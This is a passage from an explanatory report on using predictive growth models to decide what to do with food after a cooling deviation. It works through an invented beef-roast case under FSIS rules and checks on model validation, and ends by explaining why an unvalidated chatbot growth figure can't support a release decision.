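Recalibration is quick, and it would probably be enough if the 32 positives reflected contamination about 60% above the estimate at every supplier and every level of risk. But if all the extra positives came from one new supplier, a single correction would make the estimates too high for the old suppliers and leave them too low for the new one. The plants would then need to revalidate the model for the new supplier's fish. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin-cancer images, likewise found that calibration drifted between groups of patients and that a local correction with one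 parameter was unreliable.

Rules for withdrawing a model should cover missed contaminated lots as well as wrong probabilities. The salmon plant could withdraw its model if at least four of the year's 90 random cultures are positive. If only 1% of released lots were contaminated, this many positives would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The plant would then hold and test every lot, as it does when an estimate is missing. The model can keep running in the meantime without affecting release decisions, which would give the plant evidence for deciding whether to bring it back.

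If a plant can no longer afford the random cultures, it should also withdraw a model that releases lots, because it could not tell how many contaminated lots the model was letting through.

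## Worked case: a cooling failure in cooked meat

The salmon plant may need months to find out whether its model works, but after a breakdown, a plant may have only a day or two to decide what to do with the food. Suppose an American plant cooks 200 uncured beef roasts and moves them to a chiller, where the fan stops. By the time staff notice and move the meat to another chiller, it has cooled too slowly to meet the plant's critical limit.

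The plant can release the beef, test it, cook it again or destroy it. The choice depends largely on how much *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, grew while the meat was warm. Nobody has measured that growth. The bacterium forms spores, dormant cells that survive cooking and can start multiplying as the meat cools. Cooking also kills most of the other bacteria, so the survivors have little competition.

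### The limits on growth

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) explains the binding regulations in a nonbinding guideline on cooling (FSIS, 2021). For ready-to-eat roast beef, the regulations allow no more than 1 log (tenfold) growth of *C. perfringens* and no growth of *C. botulinum*, which causes botulism. The recommended models rarely predict exactly zero growth, so FSIS treats a predicted increase of up to 0.30 log, about one doubling, as no growth.

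The 1-log limit leaves some margin. According to FSIS, raw meat usually contains 100 to 1,000 *C. perfringens* spores per gram, and illness becomes a concern at about 100,000 cells per gram. A tenfold increase from 1,000 spores would give 10,000 cells per gram, a tenth of that level.

The plant uses one of the cooling schedules in the guideline. The beef must cool from 130°F to 80°F (54°C to 27°C) within 90 minutes, and from 80°F to 40°F (4°C) within another five hours. The roasts took 106 minutes to reach 80°F.

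Missing the schedule doesn't prove that growth exceeded 1 log. FSIS used the Perfringens Predictor, one of ComBase's models, to estimate growth at the slowest cooling the schedule allows, and got 0.52 log. The estimate rose to 1.02 log when the fall to 80°F took two hours, and FSIS accepts that slower schedule too. For these calculations, FSIS assumed that meat cools at a steady rate, which it notes in the guideline overestimates growth.

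### From a temperature record to predicted growth

A growth model turns temperatures into growth in four steps:

1. Find how long the bacteria take to double at each temperature.
2. Divide the time the meat spent at that temperature by the doubling time.
3. Add up the doublings and subtract the lag, which is the time the spores need before they start to multiply.
4. Multiply by 0.301, because one doubling is 0.301 log.

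The doubling times and temperature records below are invented, but the doubling times roughly reproduce the two FSIS results (0.53 and 1.04 log). The fan stops late in one version of the case, when the beef has cooled to about 90°F, and early in the other, at about 120°F. The number of doublings is in brackets.

| Beef temperature | Doubling time | Late failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
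| 130–120°F | No growth | 10 min (0) | 10 min (0) |
| 120–110°F | 12 min | 12 min (1.0) | 24 min (2.0) |
| 110–100°F | 10 min | 15 min (1.5) | 30 min (3.0) |
| 100–90°F | 16 min | 24 min (1.5) | 24 min (1.5) |
| 90–80°F | 30 min | 45 min (1.5) | 18 min (0.6) |
| 80–70°F | 60 min | 30 min (0.5) | 30 min (0.5) |
| 70–60°F | 150 min | 60 min (0.4) | 60 min (0.4) |
| 60–40°F | No growth | 120 min (0) | 120 min (0) |
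| Total | | 316 min (6.4) | 316 min (8.0) |

In this simple model, the lag uses up the time in which active cells would have doubled five times. The predicted growth is therefore

late failure: (6.4 − 5) × 0.301 = 0.42 log

early failure: (8.0 − 5) × 0.301 = 0.90 log

The beef took 106 minutes to reach 80°F in both versions, but the bacteria increased about 2.6-fold after the late failure and eightfold after the early one. The late failure produced less growth than the slowest cooling the schedule allows, because the delay came after the beef had passed the temperatures at which the bacteria grow fastest. A plant that recorded only the start and end of cooling couldn't tell the two failures apart. FSIS recommends a reading every 15 to 30 minutes between 130°F and 80°F.

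Real models use continuous equations and a gradual lag, but the lag is a weak point for them too. Without the lag, the early failure would produce 2.4 log of growth instead of 0.90. In the *Listeria* simulations by Terlizzi and colleagues, differences in the time to hundredfold growth came largely from the lag. FSIS warns that many growth models do not predict lag conservatively. For products that a plant reheats and cools again, it recommends running ComBase's general growth model with no lag.

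### Which models can support a release

FSIS recommends running a model before any laboratory tests. A plant may rely on the model alone if the model has been validated for the product, which means its predictions match or exceed the growth researchers observed. FSIS names four sets of validated models for *C. perfringens* in cooked meat, including the Perfringens Predictor. Another model, built on experiments in beef broth, failed validation because it typically predicted too little growth.

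The plant should enter at least five temperature readings, use the worst-case cooling record and keep the results on file. It also needs accurate pH and salt figures. Without them, it should assume a pH of 6.2 and 1% salt, which favour bacterial growth. FSIS mentions that entering hours as minutes, or minutes as hours, is a common mistake that no validation can prevent.

The predicted growth then determines what the plant may do:

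| *C. perfringens* | *C. botulinum* | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 log | Up to 0.30 log | Release |
| More than 1 log | Up to 0.30 log | Recook, test at least ten samples, or destroy |
| More than 1 log | More than 0.30 log | Destroy |

(The middle row also requires less than 3 log of growth of *Bacillus cereus*, another spore-forming bacterium.)

If *C. perfringens* grows by no more than 1 log, the plant doesn't have to model *C. botulinum*, which grows more slowly. If it grows more than that, the plant has to model *C. botulinum* too, but the only model FSIS can suggest for uncured meat has never passed validation, so the evidence is weaker for the deadlier bacterium.

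### Bias and accuracy factors

Suppose a software company offers the plant a new machine-learning model that isn't on the FSIS list. The plant pays a laboratory to run four trials in cooked beef. The ratios of predicted to observed doubling time are 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.1.

The *bias factor* shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. It uses logarithms so that a prediction of twice the true value and a prediction of half the true value cancel out:

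bias factor = exp(average of ln(predicted / observed))

= exp((0.182 − 0.105 + 0.405 + 0.095) / 4) = 1.16

The model's doubling times are about 16% too long. The bacteria grow faster than predicted, so the error is fail-dangerous.

The bias factor's meaning reverses if the trials compare growth rates, because a higher rate means a shorter doubling time. In their scientific opinion for EFSA, *Microbiological safety of ungulates meat intended to be frozen*, Allende, Álvarez‐Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) use growth rates and accept a bias factor between 0.87 and 1.43, so a model may overpredict growth rates by 43% but underpredict them by only 13%. Expressed in growth rates, the new model's bias factor is 1 / 1.155, or 0.866, which is just outside the range. A plant that compared the unconverted 1.16 with the range would wrongly accept the model.

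The *accuracy factor* measures the typical size of the error in either direction. It ignores the minus sign on the 0.9 trial:

accuracy factor = exp(average of |ln(predicted / observed)|)

= exp((0.182 + 0.105 + 0.405 + 0.095) / 4) = 1.22

A typical prediction is therefore off by a factor of 1.22. Allende and colleagues use a version that squares the logarithms, averages them and takes the square root. This gives large errors more weight, and the result here is 1.26. The plant needs both factors because a model with ratios of 0.5 and 2 would have a perfect bias factor of 1 but an accuracy factor of 2.

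Four trials are too few to settle much. Without the trial at 1.5, the bias factor would be 1.06, comfortably inside the range.

Allende and colleagues correct a model's predictions when its bias factor is above 1.10 or below 0.90. If the figures for the early failure had come from the new model, correcting for its 16% bias would raise them from 0.90 to 1.28 log, assuming the lag shortens in proportion, or to 1.04 log with an unchanged lag. Either result would change the decision from release to recook.

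### The acceptable prediction zone

Averages can hide a few dangerous predictions among many good ones. Thomas Oscar, a microbiologist at the US Department of Agriculture, proposed counting instead how many predictions fall within an *acceptable prediction zone*. For growth rates, the error is

relative error = (observed − predicted) / predicted

The zone runs from −0.30 to 0.15, so it allows twice as much error on the safe side as on the dangerous side. A model passes if at least 70% of its predictions fall inside. The new model's relative errors are 0.20, −0.10, 0.50 and 0.10. Only two of the four are inside the zone, so the model fails.

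For bacterial counts, the zone runs from 1 log too high to 0.5 log too low. That range may be reasonable when bacteria grow by 5 or 6 log, but here the legal limit is 1 log. A model could predict 0.8 log of growth when the true growth was 1.3 log, and the prediction would count as acceptable. The zone also does not restrict how wrong the remaining 30% of predictions may be.

### Grading the model

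Allende and colleagues graded each growth model covered in their opinion on four criteria, with 2 points for good, 1 for medium and 0 for poor. The last two columns apply the criteria to the imaginary new model.

| Criterion | Rated good | New model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions the model includes | Three, such as temperature, pH and water activity | Temperature only | 0 |
| Accuracy factor | At most 1.5 | 1.26 | 2 |
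| Data used to build it | Large and varied, in the experts' judgement | Many experiments, but only two strains | 1 |
| Independent data used to test it | Large and varied, in the experts' judgement | Four trials on one product | 0 |

The new model scores 3 out of 8. Accuracy is its best factor, so if the company advertised only that, the plant would not see the lower scores.

The EFSA experts used the totals to compare models, not to set a pass mark. When points are added up, a good grade on one criterion can offset a poor grade on another. Their opinion covers raw meat and doesn't assess *C. perfringens*, so a plant can use the criteria but not the grades. The Perfringens Predictor would do well on the first criterion because it includes temperature, pH and salt. To grade it on the others, the plant would have to consult the published research and the validation report held by Britain's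 Food Standards Agency.

The plant decides not to use the new model.

### Deciding after the late failure

Suppose the plant runs the Perfringens Predictor and gets the same results as the simple model, 0.42 log for the late failure and 0.90 log for the early one. Before the breakdown, the plant had adopted a stricter rule than the FSIS criteria, under which it releases beef without a test only if the predicted growth is 0.5 log or less. Actual growth would then stay within the limit even if the prediction were 0.5 log too low, the largest underestimate that Oscar's zone accepts.

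At 0.42 log, the plant can release the beef without waiting for laboratory results. A trained person first confirms that the readings are complete, that the thermometer is accurate and that the beef's combination of pH and salt is covered by the model's data.

The plant still has to find out why the fan stopped and prevent it from happening again. FSIS requires this whenever a plant misses a critical limit, however narrowly.

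### Deciding after the early failure

The FSIS criteria would also allow a release at the predicted 0.90 log, but that leaves little room for error. If the beef spent four more minutes between 110°F and 100°F than recorded, the simple model would predict another 0.12 log, for a total of 1.02. Because the plant takes a reading every 15 minutes from a single roast, it can't rule out four extra minutes in that range for the warmest roast, so it holds the beef.

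The plant's prediction used the default pH of 6.2, so the cheapest next step is to measure the actual pH. Lower pH slows growth considerably. One FSIS schedule allows 1 hour 45 minutes for beef to cool from 126°F to 80°F, while another allows 2 hours 45 minutes if the pH is 5.8 or lower. Both have predicted growth of about 1 log, though the low-pH schedule has a shorter second stage. If the roasts had a pH of 5.8, a new prediction might fall below 0.5 log and settle the matter. Suppose the measured pH is 6.2.

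The plant can then test the beef, using the cut-offs that FSIS recommends for predictions above 1 log. These apply to at least ten samples, chosen at random and tested separately:

- Release the lot if no sample exceeds 100 *C. perfringens* per gram and no more than two equal 100.
- Recook it if one or two samples exceed 100 and none exceeds 500.
- Destroy it if more than two samples reach 100 or any sample exceeds 500.

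Ten clean samples are modest evidence by themselves. If one roast in ten had a high count, ten samples would still all be clean 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Bacteria can also be spread unevenly within a roast, which is why FSIS has more confidence in modelling. But a prediction just below the limit and ten clean samples support each other, because a faulty thermometer could distort the prediction without affecting the laboratory's counts.

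The plant could instead recook the beef, provided it refrigerated the beef straight after the deviation or can recook it immediately. Holding the beef at 149°F (65°C) for two minutes reduces growing *C. perfringens* cells by at least 5 log. The plant then has to cool the beef again, this time on schedule. It could use the earlier cost formula to choose between testing and recooking, but not to justify releasing beef above the legal limit.

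University of Wisconsin researchers suggest that the 1-log limit may be too strict. *Product Testing Suggests USDA-FSIS Regulations for C. perfringens in Meat* (Henderson, 2026) describes their study of 2,886 ready-to-eat samples from process deviations. Only four contained detectable *C. perfringens*, and none had more than 100 per gram. The data also suggest that meat often starts with fewer bacteria than FSIS assumes, because 86.7% of 2,025 raw and partly cooked samples were below the detection limit.

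The researchers estimated a 0.00128 probability of a count above 100 per gram after a cooling deviation. That matches the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for zero cases in 2,886, so it appears to be an upper bound rather than a best estimate. But the data came from three companies that volunteered, and many samples may have come from the same few deviations. The result also depends heavily on how severe those deviations were. The study is good evidence that the roasts probably wouldn't make anyone ill, but the plant still has to meet the limit in force.

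### The record

FSIS recommends a written assessment that covers the model, its inputs, the results and the decision about the product. For the early failure, the invented record could read:

> Lot 418 consisted of 200 uncured beef roasts cooked on 12 November. The fan in chiller 1 stopped at 2:18 p.m., and at 3:10 p.m. staff moved all the roasts to chiller 2 and placed the lot on hold. The beef took 106 minutes to cool from 130°F to 80°F, against a critical limit of 90 minutes, and another 210 minutes to reach 40°F. The plant estimated bacterial growth using the uncured setting of ComBase Perfringens Predictor, which the FSIS guideline of December 2021, on file, lists as validated for this kind of product. The inputs were temperature readings every 15 minutes from one probe in the thickest roast (attached), a pH of 6.2 measured in five roasts, and the FSIS default of 1% salt, because the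 plant has no salt measurement. The model predicted 0.90 log growth of *C. perfringens*, which is within the 1-log limit but above the 0.5 log at which the plant's procedure requires testing. The plant did not model *C. botulinum* because predicted *C. perfringens* growth did not exceed 1 log. The laboratory tested ten randomly chosen roasts separately and found fewer than 10 *C. perfringens* per gram in each. The decision was to release the lot on 15 November. The food safety manager, who has HACCP training, reviewed the readings, the model's inputs and the laboratory report, and signed this record. The fan motor overheated because of a worn bearing, so the plant replaced the motor, added an alarm that sounds when the fan stops, and will inspect the bearings every month.

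An inspector could enter the attached readings into the same model and check the 0.90 figure. For the late failure, the record would show 0.42 log, no tests and release of the beef the same day.

### If the figure came from a chatbot

Now suppose that after the late failure an employee pastes the temperature readings into a chatbot, which replies that *C. perfringens* grew by 0.42 log. The figure is the same as the Perfringens Predictor's, but the plant can no longer make most of the checks that supported it:

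| Check | Perfringens Predictor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in cooked beef | FSIS accepts it | None for this version and request |
| Bias and accuracy factors | The plant can calculate them from trials | One answer gives nothing to calculate them from |
| Range of the model's data | The plant can compare its beef with it | Unknown |
| Use of the inputs | Each input has a known effect | The answer may ignore some of the readings |
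| Repeating the calculation | The same inputs give the same result | A second request may give another figure |

If the chatbot shows its working, staff can check the arithmetic. They would still have to trace the doubling times and the lag to published experiments, because the arithmetic can be right even when the doubling times are for the wrong bacterium.

Staff could also change an input and ask again. For example, another 30 minutes between 110°F and 100°F should add about 0.9 log in the simple model. If its answer barely changes, the chatbot isn't modelling growth in any useful sense. A sensible increase would be mildly encouraging, but it wouldn't show that 0.42 is right.

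A plant could calculate a chatbot's bias and accuracy factors from 50 unpublished cooling experiments with known growth, but the results would apply only to the version tested. FSIS lets a plant support an unvalidated model with laboratory samples or a comparison with other models, but once the plant has run the Perfringens Predictor for comparison, it no longer needs the chatbot's figure.

The checks become possible again if the chatbot enters the readings into the Perfringens Predictor and reports the result. Staff then have to compare its entries with the plant's record, including the units and the "cured" or "uncured" setting. FSIS reserves the cured setting for products made with at least 100 parts per million of nitrite, which slows bacterial growth, so choosing it for these roasts could make the predicted growth too low.

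Without a link between the chatbot's 0.42 and a validated model, the plant should treat that number as a missing result and keep the beef on hold. Running the Perfringens Predictor on the readings the plant already has should take only a few minutes.
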